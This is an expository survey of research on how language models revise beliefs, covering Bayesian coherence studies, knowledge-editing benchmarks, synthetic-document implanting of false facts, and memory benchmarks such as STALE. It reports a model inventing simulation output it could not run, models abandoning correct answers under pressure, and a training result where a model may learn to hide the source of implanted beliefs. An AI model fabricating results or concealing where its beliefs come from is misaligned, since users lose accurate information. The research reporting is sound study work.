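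With reasoning switched on, the same model got this case exactly right. In the simple version, the three newer models came close to the correct posterior however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that were cut off, and they often wrote thousands of words rechecking a result that was already correct. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

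The hard version needs a tool as well. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one case after two experiments, in percent:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 10.2 | 54.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| Glycorectin | 0.8 | 45.4 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| Luminase | 4.3 | 0 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7 | 0 | 26.6 | 26.1 |

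With reasoning only, the model recognised that it needed a simulation but had no means of running one, so it made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. The divergence is about 1.1 for the answer with the invented simulation and 4.9 for the answer with the zeros, even though the second answer correctly identifies the most likely protein. With access to Python, the model wrote a correct simulation, and its error fell almost to zero on this problem and across the other hard cases.

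An earlier program, BED-LLM, takes only individual likelihoods from a language model and does all the updating itself. Filbry and colleagues found that three current reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions without BED-LLM, which suggests that AI systems could handle evidence without a separate program to do the updating.

### Gaps between beliefs, updates and bets

Older results look much worse. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) showed seven models some of the measurements from 767 patient records and inferred each model's probability of diabetes from how strongly it favoured "T" over "F" as a reply. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. The models' posteriors differed by up to 30% on average from those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. The mean squared differences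 ranged from 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their square roots give typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points, with large gaps weighted more heavily.

For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated posterior predicted the real diagnosis better than the posterior the model stated directly. The likelihoods therefore contained useful information that the models failed to use, even though it is an odd task to say how probable a particular blood pressure and body mass index are for someone with diabetes. In the same six models, even the prior predicted the diagnosis better than the stated posterior, so the extra evidence made their answers worse.

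The models in the other study had to reply with a single character, so they couldn't reason first. Those in ProteinWorld also failed under that condition, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The studies also differ in that ProteinWorld supplies every number the model needs, whereas a doctor or a household's assistant has to estimate how much weight to give a test result or a tracking page. The near-exact posteriors in ProteinWorld show that current models can do the calculation, but not whether they would choose sensible likelihoods.

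Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their stated beliefs. Each model gave a probability for each of 366 open forecasting questions, then saw the market's odds and placed bets. If a model believes an event has a 70% chance and the market's odds imply 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. The models bet on the side their stated beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against it. Most of the models placed sensible bets on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Seeing the market's odds might reasonably pull a belief from 70% towards 45%, but it shouldn't push the belief below 45%. Random variation can flip a bet when the belief and the odds are close, but it can't easily explain why a model would bet against its stated belief more than half the time. The bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 85–90% between two versions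 of the betting task. The models seem to have formed a different estimate when they bet.

This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the probabilities a model states are fairly good measures of the beliefs behind its decisions, especially for capable models. They tested newer models, on decisions that didn't involve a market price the model had to both consider and bet against.

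In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether models would revise their answers when challenged, for example by being told that an answer was incorrect. A consistent model should give up answers it is unsure of more readily than ones it is sure of. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that greater confidence always went with greater persistence, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. This scale does not measure how often a model gives way overall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 24% of its correct answers when challenged.

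### Inferring the cause but missing the prediction

A model may update one belief well but fail to update another that depends on it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BayesBench* with seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, all from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They directly read the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, so the models didn't reason first.

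In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (1 + h)/(2 + t). After eight heads in ten flips, that is 9/12, or 75%. Small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Someone who tested only small models would conclude that language models react too weakly to evidence.

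The next task adds a hidden cause. The model is given 50 film ratings from one person, and it has to work out which of four types of viewer the person is and predict their rating of another film. Its distance from the correct distribution is half the sum of the absolute differences, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at identifying the viewer's type (a distance of 45, compared with 61) but worse at predicting the rating (53, compared with 28). Part of the error in the predicted rating is unavoidable, because the model had only each type's average ratings, while the correct answer used the full spread. A model that confidently predicts the average will therefore score badly even if it has identified the viewer's type.

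In the boiler example, the equivalent mistake would be to become more certain that the nine-day courier has the boiler without becoming less certain about the installer's visit.

The way models received evidence also affected their judgments. In another task, models judged who was at fault in a social conflict. They were slower to blame the person telling the story when they discussed the facts with a simulated version of that person than when they received the same facts without a discussion. Larger models partly corrected this as more facts came in.

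### Why coherence is not accuracy

An assistant can pass every check in this section and still be wrong about when the boiler will arrive. It could give a 10% chance of arrival by 8 March however the question is worded, give 90% to the opposite, and update both by Bayes' rule, even though the supplier nearly always delivers on time. Imran and colleagues give an extreme case, a model that assigns the same probability to every possible word. Its expected and observed updates are both zero, so it would get a perfect coherence score if the score were based on the difference between them, even though its probabilities are uninformative. This is one reason they chose a correlation instead.

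A model can also be well informed even though its probabilities are inconsistent. If an event and its opposite each have a 50% chance, a model that answers 52% and 51% is open to a Dutch book, but both answers are nearly right. As Yamin and colleagues point out, someone can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities.

In practice, more consistent models may also be more accurate. Among the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested, those whose updates on the diabetes records were closer to Bayes' rule also predicted the diagnosis better, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This strong correlation comes from one dataset, however, and accuracy was much more weakly linked to betting in line with stated beliefs.

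An assistant can wrongly fail to revise a conclusion and still give coherent probabilities. Suppose the supplier sends notice that delivery takes nine days, but the assistant keeps its predicted arrival date of 8 March. When asked for its likelihoods, it says the supplier would be just as likely to send that notice if delivery took five days. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way should change nothing, so the assistant's answers are consistent. To mark it wrong, the tester has to know that a supplier's notice is good evidence about delivery times, and comparing the assistant's answers with each other cannot establish that.

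## Whether a fact changed in the model's weights changes what follows from it

In most of the tests so far, the new information is in the conversation, where the model can look back at it. New information can also enter through the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Suppose an assistant learned in training that a supplier delivers in five days. The supplier slows to nine, and the company behind the assistant updates the weights. A household then asks, in a conversation that mentions neither figure, when a boiler dispatched on 3 March will arrive. If the assistant gives the delivery time as nine days but the arrival date as 8 March, five days after dispatch, it can repeat the new fact but doesn't reason with it. Tests that put the new fact in the conversation can't reveal this failure, because the model can always refer to the fact there.

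Knowledge editing means changing a fact in a model's weights. The most targeted methods find the part of the model that most strongly determines its answer about a subject, then adjust a small set of weights there until the model gives the new answer. Other methods train the model further on sentences or documents that state the new fact.

### Ripple effects

To test an edit, researchers change one fact and then ask about others, some of which should change with it and some of which shouldn't. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the benchmark RippleEdits from several thousand edits, with questions up to two steps away from the edited fact. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

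| Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
| --- | --- |
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes, to Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes, to include Nicholas's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
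| Which other siblings does Prince have? | No, Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts the model knew beforehand. Even so, three editing methods averaged just 38–66% across the models. When the ROME method failed on LLaMA, the model usually gave no answer, or a wrong or unrelated one. It gave its old answer in only about a fifth of cases. Leaving the weights unchanged and adding "Imagine that" and the new fact to the prompt worked better, by 29 points on average for LLaMA.

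*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions that require combining several facts. If the British Prime Minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should no longer be Carrie Johnson. Before editing, the model GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After ROME edited it, GPT-J gave the new facts 88.3% of the time but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. This rose to 19.9% when GPT-J wrote out the steps.

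An edit made for one test case can also change the correct answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that this made 998 of the 3,000 gold answers in MQuAKE's usual test set wrong when all the edits applied at once. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The GPT-J figures don't have this problem, because the researchers made the edits for each case separately.

### What newer tests show

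Later methods haven't solved the problem. According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), typical methods correctly update about 63% of the RippleEdits facts that should change but break about 65% of those that should stay the same.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler check. They edited a model to change the native language it gave for the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. When they then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it answered "English". All nine targeted methods they tried failed badly on such negations, on all four datasets. The models still tended to answer "English" even when the edit had stated that her language was *not* English. The edits seem to have linked her name to the word "English" without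 changing what the model treats as true about her.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied further training in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose a model learns that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. To name the head of state of her country, it has to combine that fact with what it knows about Japan's head of state. After training, the models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time, but they answered only 30% of the questions that required combining a new fact with another in this way.

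That 30% should be compared with the same models' score before the edits, when they correctly answered only 51–54% of the equivalent questions about their original facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found a similar limit in larger models that had to answer without reasoning first. Three of them could chain up to three facts from the prompt at least 94% of the time, but could chain two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, even though they knew every fact involved. A ripple-effect test therefore needs a baseline from before the edit. In Shi's experiment, the edits account for a drop of a little over 20 points, and the remaining failures reflect a general difficulty with combining remembered facts.

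The choice of questions matters just as much. For one of Shi's models, the answer to 241 of the 300 standard MQuAKE test cases was the newly taught word. For example, if Lena Hart wrote a book, the answer to "Of which country is the author of this book a citizen?" is "Japan", the word the model has just practised. Ordinary further training was enough for 81–89% correct answers on these questions. An average over all the test cases therefore mostly measures whether the model can repeat the fact.

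Shi also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers and starts looking up the head of state in the middle layers. There, the internal state for "her country" still resembled the old country more than the new one in most cases, because the training had mainly changed processing near the output. When Shi replaced this state with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in one model. So the model could do the second step but was starting from the wrong country. Training the internal state to match the new country raised accuracy on the full set of questions to 62–71%, higher than for the facts the models already knew.

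Ordinary further training also caused over-revision. In one model, only 42% of facts of the same kind about other people or things, such as other people's citizenships, stayed intact. Shi's method raised this, but only to 66%.

These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Writing "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" first puts the new fact in the model's context, which makes the second step easier. Shi's results therefore probably overstate the problem for models that reason before answering. Other ways of supplying facts don't fully solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that further training on plain text brought only marginal gains on multi-step questions. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), which tested several models including the reasoning model o4-mini, giving models the correct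 facts often helped little and sometimes made their answers worse.

### When an edit has no single correct result

All these scores depend on the tester knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one of these. Almeida and Casals found the same gap in the logical theory, using their own pair of compatriots. Edits that only deny something nearly always leave such a gap. For example, an edit that makes it false that the Prime Minister lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the Prime Minister lives instead.

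An edit also comes without a source or a surrounding conversation. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and what they meant, but the editing method gets only the sentence. Other consequences are changes in probability. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

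RippleEdits and MQuAKE avoid the worst of this problem, though not all of it, by replacing one definite answer with another and testing only conclusions within a few steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues say that Lionel Messi's country of residence changes with his team, although a footballer can live across a border from his club. Similarly, an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling doesn't settle who Carminowe's mother is, because siblings may share only one parent.

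Hase and colleagues therefore built a small world in which the correct result can be calculated. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and things from the database Wikidata, with dependencies they chose themselves. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on this corpus alone. They also gave the same data to a program that updates by Bayes' rule. It treats each sentence about where someone studied as one observation, and an edit as many observations at once. The probability of an occupation is then

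P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school),

where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a new school to 95%, and 70% of its students become politicians, compared with 10% at the old school. The person is then a politician with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 67%.

The edits used a light form of further training. In one, a woman called Grace Stone Coates gets a new university, and her most likely occupation should change from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the university but not the new occupation. The table covers all the edits after which a dependent answer should change, and shows how often the language model's answer matched the program's:

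| Question about | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

For facts that depend on the edited one, the average gap between the model's probability and the correct probability grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The edits did not affect other subjects, but they almost never changed the conclusions they should have changed.

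The 1% result is weak evidence about larger models, because this model was tiny and its probabilities for statements joined by "and" or "or" were already incoherent before any edit. The gold answer is also debatable. The corpus stated each person's occupation directly, but the formula for the gold answer infers it only from the person's school. A reader who didn't know that occupations in this world depend on schooling would still have the corpus's direct statement as a reason to believe that Coates was a producer.

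### How deeply models believe implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested much larger changes. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, including many of the consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on them. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, a targeted editing method.

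One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. An LLM judge decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses. The documents and the prompt influenced this indirect reasoning, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

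The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers kept the number at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required inference. A test that asked only for the baking temperature would have shown hardly any difference between the two models.

To test how robust the beliefs were, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model often gave up beliefs from the prompt but mostly kept those from the documents, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned about its implanted beliefs, it changed its position at most 10% of the time. Whether a model expressed an implanted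 belief sometimes depended on the question. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

In a test of revision, some of this robustness would count as a failure, since the model keeps a false belief after someone has pointed out its contradictions. A simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth did lower belief substantially. But a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, so both models may have been following the document they were given. Training was even less selective, since labelling every training document as false hardly weakened the more plausible beliefs.

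The third test used probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the implanted facts were the most absurd ones. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they hadn't touched. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise and the probe may have detected traces of that.

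Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect without retraining the model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in that part and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86%, but the model gave up these beliefs under challenge more often than beliefs instilled by training on each fact separately. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the rate further. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide the source instead of believing the fact. The measure also suits a household less well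 than it suits their research, because it excludes answers that name the prompt as the source, and someone waiting for a boiler would want to know where the nine-day figure came from. In their other tests, the original model nearly always named the prompt when it went along with a false fact.

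## Contradictions spread over separate sessions

An assistant usually learns from its user, not from further training, that a fact has changed. The household might mention the five-day delivery in one session and the nine-day delivery dozens of unrelated sessions later. The assistant has to find both messages, or its notes on them, and work out which of its earlier conclusions the second message affects.

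### When finding the latest statement is enough

The simplest tests check whether a system can give the current value of something that has changed. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's past sessions with an assistant. The sessions run to about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one. Some are "knowledge-update" questions about facts that changed over the sessions, such as the user's job or address. The users mention facts in passing, for example when asking for help with insurance for a new car. For the boiler, the question would be "How long does delivery take?" and the correct answer would be "nine days".

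The LLM judge also accepts a reply that gives the old information along with the new, so "nine days" and "nine days, not five as you first told me" get the same mark. These questions test whether an assistant has the current value, but not whether it noticed a change or rescheduled the installer.

Memory features in 2024 had trouble even keeping the right value. In August 2024, people held three to six sessions with ChatGPT and then asked it a LongMemEval question in a new session. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, correctly answered 58% of 97 questions of various types, compared with 92% when GPT-4o read the whole history. ChatGPT usually recorded a fact at once but often altered it later when compressing its notes, so it could lose a fact that nobody had contradicted.

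Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a more explicit test, FactConsolidation, as part of their benchmark MemoryAgentBench. They took pairs of true and altered facts from MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing benchmark, and put them in one long numbered list, with each altered fact after the true one. In the prompt, they explained that newer facts have larger numbers and told the system to use the newest fact when facts conflict. Single-hop questions require one fact, while multi-hop questions, such as where a person's spouse died, require several. On the longest list, of 262,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini did best in the main comparison, scoring 78% on single-hop questions and 28% on multi-hop ones.

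A system can do well on Hu and colleagues' test of "selective forgetting" by following simple rules. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe a program that contains no language model. It recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps only the latest statement about each property of each subject, and answers questions by following links between those statements. On the longest list it scored 88% and 36%, higher than GPT-5-mini on both kinds of question. The comparison is rough, because the program reads the whole list at once while the AI systems received it in pieces. Still, the result suggests that the single-hop questions test little more than finding the latest entry. Relying on a language model's judgment can even lower accuracy. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) cites a system whose accuracy rose by 10.8 points when a fixed rule,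 "take the highest number", replaced the model's attempts to resolve conflicts.

The multi-hop questions are closer to the boiler example, where the arrival date depends on both the dispatch date and the latest delivery time. But some have gold answers that break the benchmark's own rule. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India, and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. The gold answer to a question that leads to India's capital is New Delhi, although the rule requires Grosseto. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 such cases among the 800 questions, including about a third of the multi-hop questions on the longest list. A system that followed the rule perfectly could therefore score only about two-thirds on that group. The likely cause is the clash between edits that *DeepEdit* found in MQuAKE itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the gold answer on 10% of these 67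 questions and on 85% of the questions the program had solved.

FactConsolidation's scores also don't show whether a system detects that a fact has changed. *StateFuse* (2026) compared several kinds of memory on 282 FactConsolidation questions. A memory that kept only the latest statement scored 97.5%, the same as one that kept both statements and marked them as conflicting, even though only the second had the information needed to warn the user.

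A newer statement doesn't always replace an older one. Besides corrections and changes in the world, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third case, in which two statements seem to conflict but are both true in different contexts. For example, if the supplier takes five days to deliver to the town and nine to the surrounding villages, an assistant that keeps only the nine-day figure will get the delivery date wrong for anyone in town.

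### Tracking a user's changing opinions

In *BeliefShift*, from March 2026, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) test whether models can follow a user's opinions about health, politics, personal values and products. The belief in question is the user's, and the model has to report it. Each of the 2,400 simulated histories has 10 to 50 sessions, and one of four things happens from one session to the next:

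- The user's opinion stays the same.
- New evidence changes it.
- The user contradicts an earlier position.
- No new evidence appears, but the conversation gives the model an opening to push the user towards a different opinion.

Human annotators rate the user's opinion after each session on several scales from −1 to 1. The benchmark's measure of revision accuracy is the average, over the sessions with new evidence, of

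1 − ‖b̂ₜ − bₜ‖ / (‖bₜ₋₁ − bₜ‖ + ε),

where bₜ₋₁ and bₜ are the user's opinions before and after the session, b̂ₜ is the model's report of the new opinion, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a user's trust in a treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A model that reports 0.2 scores 1, and one that reports 0.3 scores 0.75. A model that still reports 0.6 scores about 0, so it gets no credit for simply repeating the old opinion. A report of 0.8 would score −0.5, although Myakala and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1.

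Their measure of resistance to drift works less well. For sessions without new evidence, it compares the direction the model's report moved with the direction the user's real opinion moved. The real opinion isn't supposed to move in these sessions, and if it doesn't, the published formula gives a perfect score whatever the model reports. This makes it hard to interpret the main finding, a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. The seven models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

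### Conflicts that nobody points out

People often don't announce that something they said earlier is out of date. The scenarios in *STALE*, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues from May 2026, are all implicit conflicts of this kind, like the one between cycling to work and a broken leg. A pair of messages has to meet two conditions:

1. **Incompatibility.** The new message, combined with general knowledge, implies that a belief supported by the old message no longer holds.
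2. **No explicit correction.** Neither the new message nor any other message after the old one denies the old belief, corrects it or describes it as outdated. "I no longer cycle" would break this condition.

In half of the 400 scenarios, both messages are about the same matter. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, in which a change in one matter undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the cycling. The nine-day notice causes both kinds of conflict. It contradicts the five-day estimate of the delivery time, and it also conflicts with the installer's visit, which is a separate matter.

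The researchers built each scenario in four steps:

1. They picked one of 104 everyday attributes, such as means of commuting, and had a language model invent a person and write a message that gives the attribute a stable value.
2. A language model wrote a second message, set days to years later. For a same-matter conflict, this message implies a new value of the attribute without naming it. For a propagated conflict, the model chose a different attribute that influences the first, and wrote about a change in that one.
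3. Another prompt had a model check that each message was plausible on its own, that the two conflicted, and that the conflict was implicit. Pairs that failed went back for rewriting. People then reviewed and edited the pairs that passed.
4. Two models played user and assistant to turn each message into a full session. The researchers placed the two sessions among 48 unrelated ones, mostly taken from LongMemEval.

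The messages are hard to find in such a long history, and hard to connect because the conflict between them is implicit. A poor score can come from either difficulty, which Chao and colleagues accept because a real assistant has to deal with both.

### Three ways to ask about the broken leg

For the cyclist, the benchmark's three probes and their pass criteria look like this:

| Probe | Example | The reply passes if it |
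| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognises that the old information may no longer hold |
| False presupposition | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Objects to the assumption or mentions the new situation |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest how I should get to work this week? | Recommends something that suits the new situation |

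The next table shows pass rates for some of the systems, in percent. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini. The other systems are plain models, most of which received the whole history. The history is too long for GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers removed some of the unrelated sessions from its copy.

| System | Same matter: direct | Same matter: presupposition | Same matter: ordinary | Propagated: direct | Propagated: presupposition | Propagated: ordinary | Overall |
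| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the plain models by a wide margin. For same-matter conflicts, it almost always answered direct questions correctly, but it objected to only 30% of the false presuppositions. It did worse on propagated conflicts than on same-matter ones on all three probes. A test that used only direct questions about same-matter conflicts would have shown almost no errors.

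The low scores on false presuppositions are partly a matter of interpretation, because a model that goes along with the request hasn't necessarily failed to understand the earlier sessions. The question comes after the whole history, so "since the user cycles every day" is the most recent statement about cycling. A model that trusts the latest information could conclude that the leg has healed. Someone with a broken leg may also still want to look after the bike. The best reply would still mention the injury, because the user may have forgotten to allow for it, and a reminder does no harm if the leg has healed.

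Ordinary requests have the opposite weakness, because a system can pass them without noticing the conflict. For example, an assistant that recommends the bus to everyone will give the cyclist suitable advice. This may be why some systems, such as GPT-5.4 on propagated conflicts, did better on ordinary requests than on direct questions. A reply can also pass without telling the user that anything has changed, so tests need to measure separately whether it does.

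Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models to see when they connect the two sessions. While the models read the later session, their attention to the earlier one was barely higher than to an unrelated session next to it. When they reached the question, they attended clearly to both. On ordinary requests, correct answers tended to come with more attention to the new session relative to the old. This suggests that the models mostly sort out the evidence about the user when a question arrives, rather than as they read, which would help explain why the question's wording matters so much. However, the evidence is only a correlation from up to 20 scenarios per group, and attention doesn't fully determine a model's answer.

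### Retrieved but not used

Of the five existing memory systems in the study, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini, the model they all run on. The other four scored between 5% and 8%, even though a memory system can pick the few relevant notes out of a long history.

LightMem usually found the new evidence but often failed to use it, even more often with the other two probes than with direct questions. Its 20 retrieved notes included the new evidence for 68% of the ordinary requests, and it still failed 79% of those. When it retrieved the new evidence for probes containing a false presupposition, it failed 99% of the time. The old note ranked first for 88% of the direct questions and the new one for 5%. Searching by similarity naturally produces this ranking, because a question about cycling resembles a note about cycling more than a note about a broken leg.

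In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The system answered correctly when asked directly whether the user had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the old note first and the best Austin note tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

The problem starts when LightMem stores the notes. When new evidence came in, the system looked up similar notes that might need updating, and the outdated one was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of these outdated notes for a change. Both the old and new notes then stayed in storage with nothing to show which was current, and GPT-4o-mini had to work that out again for each question.

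### Deciding at storage time what is out of date

Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision as soon as new information arrives. It sorts facts about the user into a fixed set of categories, such as health, living situation and transport. Each new session goes through three steps:

1. A language model extracts any changes in the user's situation, such as the broken leg.
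2. The system collects older notes that the change might affect. It looks in the same category, in others that a language model expects the change to reach (here, transport), and briefly through the rest.
3. A language model decides whether each of these notes still holds, is outdated, or needs replacing. If the old fact is no longer safe to rely on but the new one is unclear, the system marks the current value as unknown, which is a withdrawal in the sense of the formal theory.

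CUPMem checks what a question presupposes and answers only from notes that are still valid. Like Doyle's truth maintenance system, it follows the effects of a change as soon as the change happens. But it has no record of justifications, so it has to guess the connections.

With the same underlying model, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false presuppositions. On ordinary requests, CUPMem passed 32% of tests with same-matter conflicts and 43% of those with propagated ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking a note as outdated stops the system from repeating it, but the model still has to infer that a request for travel advice depends on the state of the user's leg.

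The 68% is also hard to interpret because all 400 scenarios contain a conflict. A system that answered every question by warning that the old information might be out of date would pass all the direct questions and perhaps all the false presuppositions, for a total of up to 67%. CUPMem clearly does more than this, since it also passes more than a third of the ordinary requests. But without control scenarios that have no conflict, the benchmark doesn't measure how many valid notes CUPMem discards. In the boiler example, a system that discards too much might correctly drop the installer's visit but also drop the gas inspection.

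### Is the old information really out of date?

The gold answers are based on the assumption that the new message makes the old belief untenable, but in some scenarios it only makes the belief less likely. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland. Later they mention finding a bark scorpion in their boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, because these scorpions live in deserts. The scorpion is good evidence that the user was in a desert that day, but much weaker evidence that they live there, because they could be on holiday or staying with relatives.

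Another scenario gives stronger evidence that a user has moved. The user had been sealing windows against coastal damp, but in a later session talks about sweeping red grit off stucco walls and checking the watering system for desert plants. People rarely do such chores on holiday, so the user has most likely moved, though they might be looking after someone else's house.

Whether a cautious answer passes depends on the probe. Under the rubric for direct questions, "they may have moved" passes, because the reply only has to recognise that the old belief is possibly no longer valid. "I can't tell where they live" fails because it claims ignorance, although it is a defensible answer in the scorpion example. Under the rubric for ordinary requests, a reply fails if it is too generic or vague. If the user asks what to plant this month, a sensible assistant might ask where they are now, or give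 advice for both climates, and the judge could mark either reply wrong. The judge does lean towards failing acceptable replies, having rejected 7 of 42 replies to ordinary requests that human graders accepted.

Other changes are real but temporary. A broken leg rules out cycling for some weeks, after which the old information is right again. To allow for this, the researchers had a language model estimate the latest date the new situation would still apply, and moved the date of the questions where necessary. This keeps the gold answer for the travel advice correct, but whether someone with a leg in a cast "still cycles to work" remains ambiguous, since a reasonable person could answer "yes, but not at the moment".

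At least one member of the research team reviewed each scenario in *STALE*, with instructions to reject pairs that were only loosely connected. Belief-R had five people answer each question and dropped about 35% of the questions because too few people agreed on the answer. A similar check would show how many of the conflicts in *STALE* most people would accept. For uncertain conflicts, testers could ask the system for the probability that the old belief still holds and compare it with people's estimates. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) separately tests conflicts that no amount of evidence in the history can settle.

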